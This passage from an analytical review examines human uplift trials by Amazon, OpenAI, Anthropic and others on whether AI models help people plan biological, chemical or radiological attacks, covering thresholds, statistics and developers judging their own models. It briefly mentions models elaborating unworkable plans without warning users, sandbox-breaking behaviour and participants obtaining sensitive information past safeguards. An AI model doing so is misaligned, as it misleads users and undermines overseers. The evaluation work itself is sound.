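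There are other possible explanations. Planners may have used excellent advice badly, especially when asking short, separate questions, or the advice may have concerned the easier stages. There could also have been gains too small or inconsistent to pass the rule. It is also unclear what the experts were rating, because the paper describes the test in one place as a rating of plans and in another as a rating of conversations, and a very good conversation can still lead to a mediocre plan.

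An earlier Amazon document shows a similar gap between what a model knows and how much it helps. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model scored 29 percent on the VCT virology questions, on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent even with internet access. Yet a trial by Nemesys Insights placed the model below the threshold for biological weapons. The trial did find uplift in the radiological domain, which the automated tests would have missed because they covered only chemistry and biology.

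Krishna and colleagues report nearly 800 participants. Their results follow the same pattern as those in the July paper, so the two documents may describe the same trial, but neither says so. If they do, more than 250 people are missing from the later analysis, and it would be important to know why.

### Why the two kinds of uplift diverged

In at least one domain, generative and revisionist uplift were both statistically significant but in opposite directions, so the model improved plans in one situation and made them worse in the other. Gupta and colleagues don't name the domain in their discussion. They argue that creating and refining a plan are different abilities and that studying only one would be misleading.

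The radiological estimates give an idea of how this could happen. Technical experts put the chance of delivery at 28 percent for plans written with the model from the start and 17 percent for revised plans. Operational experts rated the revised plans higher, at 28 percent compared with 21 percent. These figures measure final levels, not how much either group improved, but they suggest that the model affected technical and operational work differently.

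One plausible explanation is that people become attached to a plan they have already written. Someone who has the model from the start can let it influence the basic approach, on which the technical quality of everything else depends. Someone who brings it in later may ask only for improvements to an approach that was wrong from the beginning. Revision can also make a plan worse if a changed part no longer fits the others.

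The revised plans may have higher operational scores because planners had another four hours to improve logistics and precautions. The trial had no group that revised its plans unaided, so it can't separate the effect of the extra time from the model's.

### Whether the radiological result meets the rule

Under the rule, the same score must show a significant gain of at least 10 percent of the scale in both the generative and revisionist comparisons. The written results for the radiological domain mention only generative uplift in technical scores, and the recommendations for follow-up work also mention only generative uplift.

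A matching gain is possible, because the technical experts' estimate of 17 percent for revised plans would be an improvement of at least 10 points if the original plans averaged 7 percent or less. The paper's colour-coded chart of individual scores, which marks in red any score that passed in both comparisons, is worth checking before relying on the word "material". If no radiological score passed in both, the study misapplied its own definition, but the domain still showed strong generative uplift, so the error would hardly be a reason to worry less about the model.

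The overall verdict is also confusing. A summary table describes the model as below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. The criteria include no method for combining domains, and Gupta and colleagues argue that each domain needs a separate evaluation. The threshold in Amazon's policy refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological weapon. According to the main results table, radiological plans passed all four tests, so by the study's own rule the model exceeded the threshold in that domain.

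### Who ran the trial and who set the thresholds

Amazon was evaluating its own model, and seven of the paper's eleven authors worked there when they did the research. The other four are from Nemesys Insights, which Krishna and colleagues call an independent auditor. Nemesys helped Amazon write the criteria, ran the trial and co-authored the paper, so it was not independent in the usual sense. Amazon published an unfavourable result, which makes it less likely that the company designed the study to find nothing. But it hasn't named the model, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

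Several of the thresholds were judgement calls. The 10 percent threshold for expert-level ratings and the 70 percent threshold for interactive instruction came from discussions with experts. Setting thresholds in advance is still valuable, because it prevents researchers from choosing ones that give the answer they want. A public registration of the plan would let readers confirm that the thresholds were set in advance. Gupta and colleagues describe one study as preregistered in a table comparing earlier work, but they don't describe their own that way.

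Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The group sizes add up to 531 people, but the paper gives the total as 527. It also counts 67 experts in one place but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts in another, a total of 78. The radiological and nuclear domains each had 11 technical experts, and the paper mentions that these were largely the same people, so double counting probably explains the difference of 11. The paper also states that RAND tested GPT-4, although RAND never named its chatbots. None of this would change the main result, but it suggests that no one checked the paper very carefully.

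### Mitigation and the second test

Under its policy, Amazon first tests a model's maximum capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon then tests whether the safeguards are adequate before releasing it. After the radiological finding, the company updated its content filters and added training examples aimed at the kinds of help that had produced the uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that the model was below the thresholds in a second test with the same criteria.

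They give no scores or participant numbers for that test, so it is hard to know how much changed. The radiological result had been only slightly above the threshold, so a small drop would have brought it under. Some drop was likely anyway, because when researchers retest only high results, chance alone tends to make the second scores lower. It is also unclear whether the model had lost the relevant ability or had learned to refuse.

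Krishna and colleagues describe similar measures for Nova 2.0 Lite (stronger filters and more monitoring). They also write that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirmed that the existing safeguards were effective. A lack of uplift doesn't show this, because it could equally mean that the model had little to offer beyond what a search engine could find.

Neither measure reaches people who download a model and run it privately, as they can with Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released in December.

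## Developers' own trials and the thresholds they feed

OpenAI published an uplift trial before Amazon did, in January 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has run several since 2025, all of them much smaller than Amazon's. These trials concern biological weapons. Anthropic uses the results, together with automated tests and experts' opinions, to decide what safeguards a new model needs.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

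OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered risky questions without refusing.

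Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of a threat chain. Every task involved a different biological agent, to limit the dangerous knowledge anyone could take away. This sensible precaution meant the trial couldn't test whether GPT-4 helped people fit the stages together, which is a large part of planning.

A specialist from Gryphon Scientific, which had also worked on RAND's trial, graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the grades. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 didn't save people time. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might only mean that chatbots write at length,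 while people using a search engine don't write down everything they find.

Only the biologists had the version of the chatbot that didn't refuse, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards. It therefore doesn't show that experts gain more from a chatbot than students do. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

With about 25 people in each group, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. OpenAI therefore cautioned against relying on statistical significance alone. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the level it had chosen as a sign of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

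OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and might help experts find information. RAND had described a similar result less cautiously in its press release that month, and both results are now dated.

### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the documents it releases with a model to describe the model's tests. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports that the control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

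Groups this small can't give a precise estimate, but Anthropic only needed to know whether it could rule out dangerous uplift. After considering this trial and its other tests, it decided that it couldn't. So it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic was running trials in which biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. These trials test written planning, and Anthropic stresses in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

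Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points. They also checked it for 18 critical failures, errors that would each cause the whole procedure to fail. These are the average numbers of critical failures that Anthropic reported:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
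| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 trial had a control group of 11 people. The later trial, of Mythos Preview, had a control group of only six, and the model's users did significantly better than that group. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, gives the control group's average as 11.6 critical failures, a figure worth checking against the chart in the system card. The later trial had 28 participants, though writers sometimes say 33, which includes five protocols produced by the model alone.

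Everyone had 16 hours for the task, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the later groups over three. That may be why people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. With groups of ten, chance could also explain the difference. A difference of one error is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than the other.

The five runs without a person are the extra condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors alone as biologists made with its help, so the biologists don't seem to have corrected many of its mistakes. (The runs used a wider set of tools, so the comparison isn't exact.)

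### Why fatal errors matter more than the average score

Suppose a volunteer's festival plan earns 90 percent of the available points for its stages, food, toilets and publicity, but the festival can't happen because the volunteer forgot to book a site. A less polished plan that earns 70 percent and includes a site is much more useful. The count of critical failures shows how far a plan is from working, which an average score can hide because points for one part make up for points lost on another.

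Anthropic said in advance that it would consider the protocol result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. If the 18 errors were independent and equally likely, protocols with no critical failure would stop being rare at roughly that threshold. About 15 percent of protocols would have none at an average of 1.8, compared with about 0.7 percent at Mythos Preview's average of 4.3.

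The errors were probably not independent. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants made at least four. Since the average was 4.3, most participants must have made four or five, which is less variation than chance would normally produce. The model's own protocols had three to five. One explanation is that nearly everyone made the same few errors because the model made them. If so, the chance of a flawless protocol was even lower than 0.7 percent, but one improvement in a later model could remove several errors from every participant's protocol.

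Some critical errors are also easier to fix than others. Someone who knows a specialist, or who can make repeated attempts, might correct two errors quite easily. In that person's hands, a protocol with two errors is much more dangerous than one with eleven, even though both would fail as written.

### Ratios and differences

According to secondary accounts, the average scores in the Mythos Preview trial were 0.64 of the maximum with the model and 0.37 in the control group. The uplift is 0.27 as a difference and 1.73 as a ratio. Both measures are valid, but they can lead to different conclusions.

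A rise from 0.04 to 0.07 has about the same ratio, but both plans would be nearly worthless. A rise from 0.70 to 0.97 would turn a flawed plan into an almost complete one, and it has the same difference of 0.27 but a ratio of only 1.39. A developer would therefore worry more about the first rise if it set its threshold as a ratio, and more about the second if it used a difference.

A ratio also has a ceiling when scores have a maximum. If the control group averages 0.37 out of 1, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 2.7. If better search engines raise that average to 0.60, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, so no model could reach a developer's threshold of 2.

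The same accounts report an uplift ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The ratio of 1.73 for Mythos Preview therefore makes the newer model look less helpful, although its users made fewer critical errors. Each ratio depends on a different small control group, so a few strong or weak people in either group could reverse the order. Publishing both averages behind each ratio, the spread of individual scores and the number of plans without a critical failure would avoid most of this confusion.

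### How Anthropic turns results into decisions

In April 2026, Anthropic's policy defined two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers people with more resources, such as teams backed by experts, and new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

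Anthropic does not rely on a single score to decide whether a model has reached CB-1 or CB-2. For Mythos Preview, it asked more than a dozen specialists to explore attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant that it provided rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of CB-2. The median was 2, and no one gave a 4.

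The specialists' ratings therefore supported CB-1, while the protocol trial result was well below its threshold. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway, which is reasonable when a mistake could do so much harm. It had faced similarly mixed evidence with Opus 4. That model exceeded the experts' average on a virology benchmark but beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, when the threshold was more than 80 percent. Anthropic considered the virology benchmark too easy to be useful by then, and thought human grading had made the scores on the 33 questions unreliable.

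Anthropic reached its lower level because it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI did much the same. Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices with a basic relevant background to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied that rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

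### The moving line at CB-2

Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether its models cross the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It wrote in the same passage that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It has since said much the same about Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that significant uplift would mean giving a malicious person capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

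These statements are hard to reconcile with the April definition, under which a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" such people make new weapons of extreme destructiveness. Anthropic changed the definition in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a model now has to "functionally substitute" for expertise to cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes to its policy.

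Anthropic rewrote the threshold soon after conceding that a model might meet the old wording, which looks bad. But the new wording may well be closer to what Anthropic originally intended. In April, before it released Mythos 5, the company pointed out that on a very literal reading many existing models already gave significant help, simply by making people more productive. It said it had meant a major step change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. An earlier version of the policy had also described helping junior biologists to approach the abilities of a state weapons programme. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the change if someone other than Anthropic had approved it.

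Under the new definition, Anthropic decided in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, "with some uncertainty", not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. As a result, the public gets Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

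### From control groups to expert judgment

Human trials have become a small part of what developers publish. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but not for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run a trial in 2024, but it was presumably too old to count by then. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro includes biology benchmark results. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 mentions tests of whether the model would help malicious users but gives no figures.

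Because automated tests are quick to repeat, Anthropic runs them on several versions of a new model and reports the highest score. Human trials take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used the automated tests to check that the released version had similar abilities. But Ellison and colleagues found that many such tests are now too easy for current models. On the VCT virology questions, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, more than twice the experts' average, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card.

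Anthropic still recruits people, but some of its recent exercises are not strictly uplift trials. In another part of the Mythos Preview evaluation, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Anthropic describes no control group. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans would succeed, and found no plan that was likely to succeed and had also benefited greatly from the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on an unworkable idea without telling the user it wouldn't work. A control group would have shown whether biologists abandon such ideas sooner when they work alone.

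Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 did. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

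These estimates depend on people imagining what would have happened without the model, which researchers could observe directly with a control group. Graders may overestimate the time saved if the model has padded a report with material that no one would have bothered to write by hand. Even if the estimates are right, the results suggest that people could produce plans much faster but the plans still wouldn't work. The added speed is still planning assistance, and a single uplift score can easily miss it.

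One likely reason for the shift towards expert judgment is lack of time. Anthropic announced new Mythos models in April, June, September and November 2026, and recruiting, vetting and grading a large group for each one would be slow. Another likely reason is that the company already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so a trial with undergraduates could no longer change its decision. It instead tests people with doctorates and checks whether the models help with new weapons. This is reasonable for choosing safeguards, but it gives outsiders little evidence about how much the newest models help ordinary people. The system cards also concentrate on the largest biological and chemical disasters, so they provide hardly any evidence about help with shootings or other smaller attacks.

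### Developers as their own examiners

Each of these companies chooses the task, the participants, the graders and the threshold, and then decides whether its own product has crossed that threshold. A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or restrict its customers, so it has a reason to prefer a reassuring answer. When the evidence is mixed, it can reach that answer without falsifying anything, by giving more weight to the tests that came out well.

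thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but objects that the company never specified what result would have changed its mind. He also thinks that modest improvements from one model to the next create the "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic partly guards against this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. But a fixed starting point doesn't help much without an equally clear end point.

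*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how the company reached it. The reviewers note that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three assessed help with chemical weapons. They also suspect that one automated test of biological design understated the model's ability. Human specialists could spend two to three hours on the test, time the reviewers value at $150 to $250 an hour, while the model's allowance of text cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, though their own prices work out to 6 to 15 times.

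The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 mainly object that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outsiders access for other risks. Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed the company's claims about automated AI research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished evidence for that review, including an internal review and some monitoring results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want the same for biology. They note that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has already carried out a similar review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, which suggests that this is feasible.

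Anthropic reports that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested Opus 4.5 before its release, and that their work covered CBRN weapons. The British institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the article mentions these testers in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model, not with help for people planning attacks.

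Companies have a good reason to withhold some details. OpenAI kept most of its tasks and its grading rubric private in 2024 because they could have served as a guide for attackers. That reason doesn't apply to group sizes, average scores, the spread of results or the rule for reaching a decision, which would not help anyone build a weapon. A developer can show the dangerous parts to a vetted reviewer.

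Access of that kind matters because a company can also be wrong about its safeguards. Constantin reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons filters off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company disclosed this itself and downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that government agencies or licensed organisations should test frontier models, and that regulators should be able to block a release if they find the risk unacceptable.

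## Whether a better plan leads to a completed task

The trials described so far graded plans and protocols on paper, so they couldn't show whether anyone could have carried them out. Two studies from February 2026 give some idea of how much that matters. Both compared novices who had access to leading models from mid-2025 with novices who didn't. In one, they worked on hard biology problems at a computer, and those with models did far better. In the other, they spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and very few finished the work, with or without models.

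### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers were mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten of the novices had backgrounds such as English or philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding or design task, with or without models. The longest tasks had a 13-hour limit.

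Accuracy was about 5 percent in the control group and just over 17 percent among novices with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large uplift, but by this measure novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and is larger than the ratio of their accuracies.

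Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the VCT virology questions, novices with models scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts and 5 percent for novices without models. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On two of the task sets, the best model alone scored 49 and 61 percent, while novices using models scored 25 and 42 percent. The novices were evidently losing some of the value of the advice, a loss that Vaccaro and colleagues wanted trials to measure. The main exception was a set of very difficult short-answer questions, on which novices with models scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

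Models made no clear difference on one long design problem in virology, where the control group scored 58 percent and people with models scored 53 percent. The organisers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, which would explain why the models' advantage disappeared. The result is only weak evidence, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

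The study's most alarming figure is that, according to its summary, 89.6 percent of participants with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the main text, the same figure is the share who gave "no indication of difficulty", which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't write about it. The percentage also corresponds to 69 people out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once. Exam-like questions also probably trigger fewer refusals than a request for help with an attack. Still, the finding does show that safeguards seldom interfered with this kind of work.

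### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and tried to complete five tasks. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI search features blocked.

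Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory stocked with low-risk materials. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try each task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that models the work of producing a virus. The staff who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The team had publicly registered its main measure before the trial began.

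That measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with models completed all three, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the control group.

### A result near the floor

A test that nearly everyone fails can't distinguish well between people who are slightly better and slightly worse at the task, a problem researchers call a floor effect. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

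The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 7 percent to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. With five successes in the control group, about 13 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

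A trial can detect a very large effect even when few people in the control group succeed. If models had enabled 40 percent of novices to finish, the effect would have been clear. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with models raising the success rate much above 17 percent, but they are compatible with models doubling or halving it.

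The few people who finished also seem to have been unusually capable. People had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt one of the other core tasks, so anyone who completed that later task had done both. If success at the later task were unrelated to success at the remaining one, multiplying their success rates would give the share of people who finished. The result is about 3 percent with models and 2 percent without, well below the observed rates. Multiplying the average chances of success at each stage of a threat chain can therefore underestimate how many people will complete it, because someone who is good at one stage is often good at the next.

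### Signs of a smaller benefit

The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells (cell culture), which 68.8 percent of people with models completed, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059). People with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

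Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was statistically significant. Leaving people out can undo the balance that random assignment creates, but here the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). The difference was still one significant result among several comparisons.

To get a steadier estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that shows how likely each plausible effect is. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this sort by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that they help at all is 85.5 percent. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it makes better use of the data.

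People with models also got further within tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up at every later step.

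*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with a model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

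After a second attempt, the total with a model was four. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but its account of the second attempts implies two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which made the task easier for both groups. So the Los Alamos task was probably too easy to reveal much uplift, while the core sequence in the larger trial was too hard.

### Why good answers didn't become finished work

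Laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video lets people watch someone do the work. In an early version of the study at Los Alamos, a chatbot that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

But a lack of manual skill doesn't explain all the results. Growing cells requires avoiding contamination and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The researchers expected novices to struggle with this, yet more than half the control group succeeded, and models seemed to help most on this task. The control group did better on only one task, which began with desk work to choose the right materials from a long list. People who used models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right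 ones, because the models often gave wrong answers at that stage. Some of the failures in the laboratory therefore began with bad written advice.

Novices may also have asked poor questions. They had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph. A picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. People who used models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which counts against this explanation, but the comparison is hard to interpret because people who are stuck may ask more questions.

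Errors are another likely cause. A novice may lose several days to a bad suggestion that an expert could recognise and ignore. In the computer study, people with models averaged only about 45 percent on answers they said they were completely certain of. People who used models in the laboratory seem to have noticed the problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think the models were less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

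How long the gap lasts depends on which of these causes matters most. Better models and more experienced users would lead to fewer bad questions and undetected errors, perhaps quickly, but manual skill would still take practice. The trial can't separate the causes, and the two studies' results may differ partly because their participants and tasks were different.

### Objections to the laboratory trial

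Critics have objected that the participants worked under restrictions no attacker would accept. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they couldn't send messages, use other companies' models or study at home. Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice learning without outside help. The ban on messages applied to both groups, so it didn't make the comparison unfair, but it may have changed the size of the effect. Someone who can write to a specialist may need a model less, or may use it to write a better message.

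Refusals are less of a concern here than in RAND's trial because the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off, though the models themselves may still have tended to refuse. Other critics make the opposite complaint, that an attacker couldn't get a leading model without these filters and would more likely download a model and retrain it. This trial didn't test a retrained model.

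The organisers also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the results into one continuous project. A real novice would not have this help. But a determined attacker could work for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

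The most important objection is that the trial tested novices. People with a few years of training could gain a dangerous ability from a model well before novices do, so evaluators who wait until a novice trial shows uplift could notice the danger late. Novices still deserve attention because there are far more of them.

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, largely accepts this point. Writing for METR (2026), he says the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat and that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. He expects those trials to be more difficult, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Like one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, he warns that people may get more from the same models with practice.

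### Newer models

No one seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months to check the faster tests that developers run on each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, but Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site has said it will repeat the trial.

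Some evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points to a larger effect. AISI found that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This result concerns written protocols, so it is closer to the computer study than to the laboratory trial. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protocols written by models have proved feasible in a laboratory. That shows the instructions can work, but not how often a novice would succeed with them.

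AISI also reports that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning hands-on laboratory work. The larger trial's results are consistent with this, since four people with models completed its core sequence, but five people without models also did.

### Reading a grade as a probability

Trials of attack plans, including Amazon's, often ask experts to estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. The laboratory trial provides a rare check on estimates of this kind, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions:

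| Who made the prediction | Finish without models | Finish with models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The virologists knew far more about the work, yet their median prediction was between four and five times too high for the control group and nearly eight times too high for the group with models. The groups were small, so their order could be partly due to chance. But experts may well struggle to imagine how many ways a beginner can fail at work that experts do routinely.

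It helps to separate two chances that a grader may combine in one estimate:

chance of success = chance that the plan is sound × chance that this person can carry out a sound plan

Suppose experts think 60 percent of festival plans written with a model are sound, compared with 30 percent of those written without one, but only one volunteer in ten could run a festival from a sound plan. The chances of a successful festival are then 6 percent and 3 percent. The model still doubles the chance of success, but the difference is only 3 percentage points, compared with 30 for the plans. The doubling also assumes that the model doesn't affect how likely volunteers are to carry out a sound plan. The ratio would be higher if the model also gave good advice on the day, and lower if it encouraged volunteers to write plans too ambitious for them.

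Expert grades are therefore more useful for comparing plans than for predicting how often attacks would succeed. Amazon used them for prediction in its reliability test, which compared graders' estimates with the record of past attempts. Its graders may have made more allowance for failure than the virologists did, but no one has checked. Researchers could check this by asking graders to assess harmless plans that people then carry out.

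Finishing the laboratory work is also only one stage of an attack. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with models finished, compared with 5 percent of the control group. This fivefold difference roughly doubled the forecasters' median estimate, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak, whether by accident or on purpose.

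All of this evidence comes from biology, where carrying out a plan takes long, technical work. A shooting takes much less technical work, so a sound plan may be more likely to lead to a completed attack. Discounting experts' grades by the same amount as in biology could therefore make a dangerous plan look safe.

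## Measuring the help that comes from predictions

The trials described so far mostly measured help with writing a plan or following instructions. A model can also help a planner by predicting which option would work or how other people would respond. For example, a festival organiser might ask whether a Friday opening would attract more people than a Saturday one, or whether the neighbours would object to a later finish. The answers could change the plan even though they contain no instructions.

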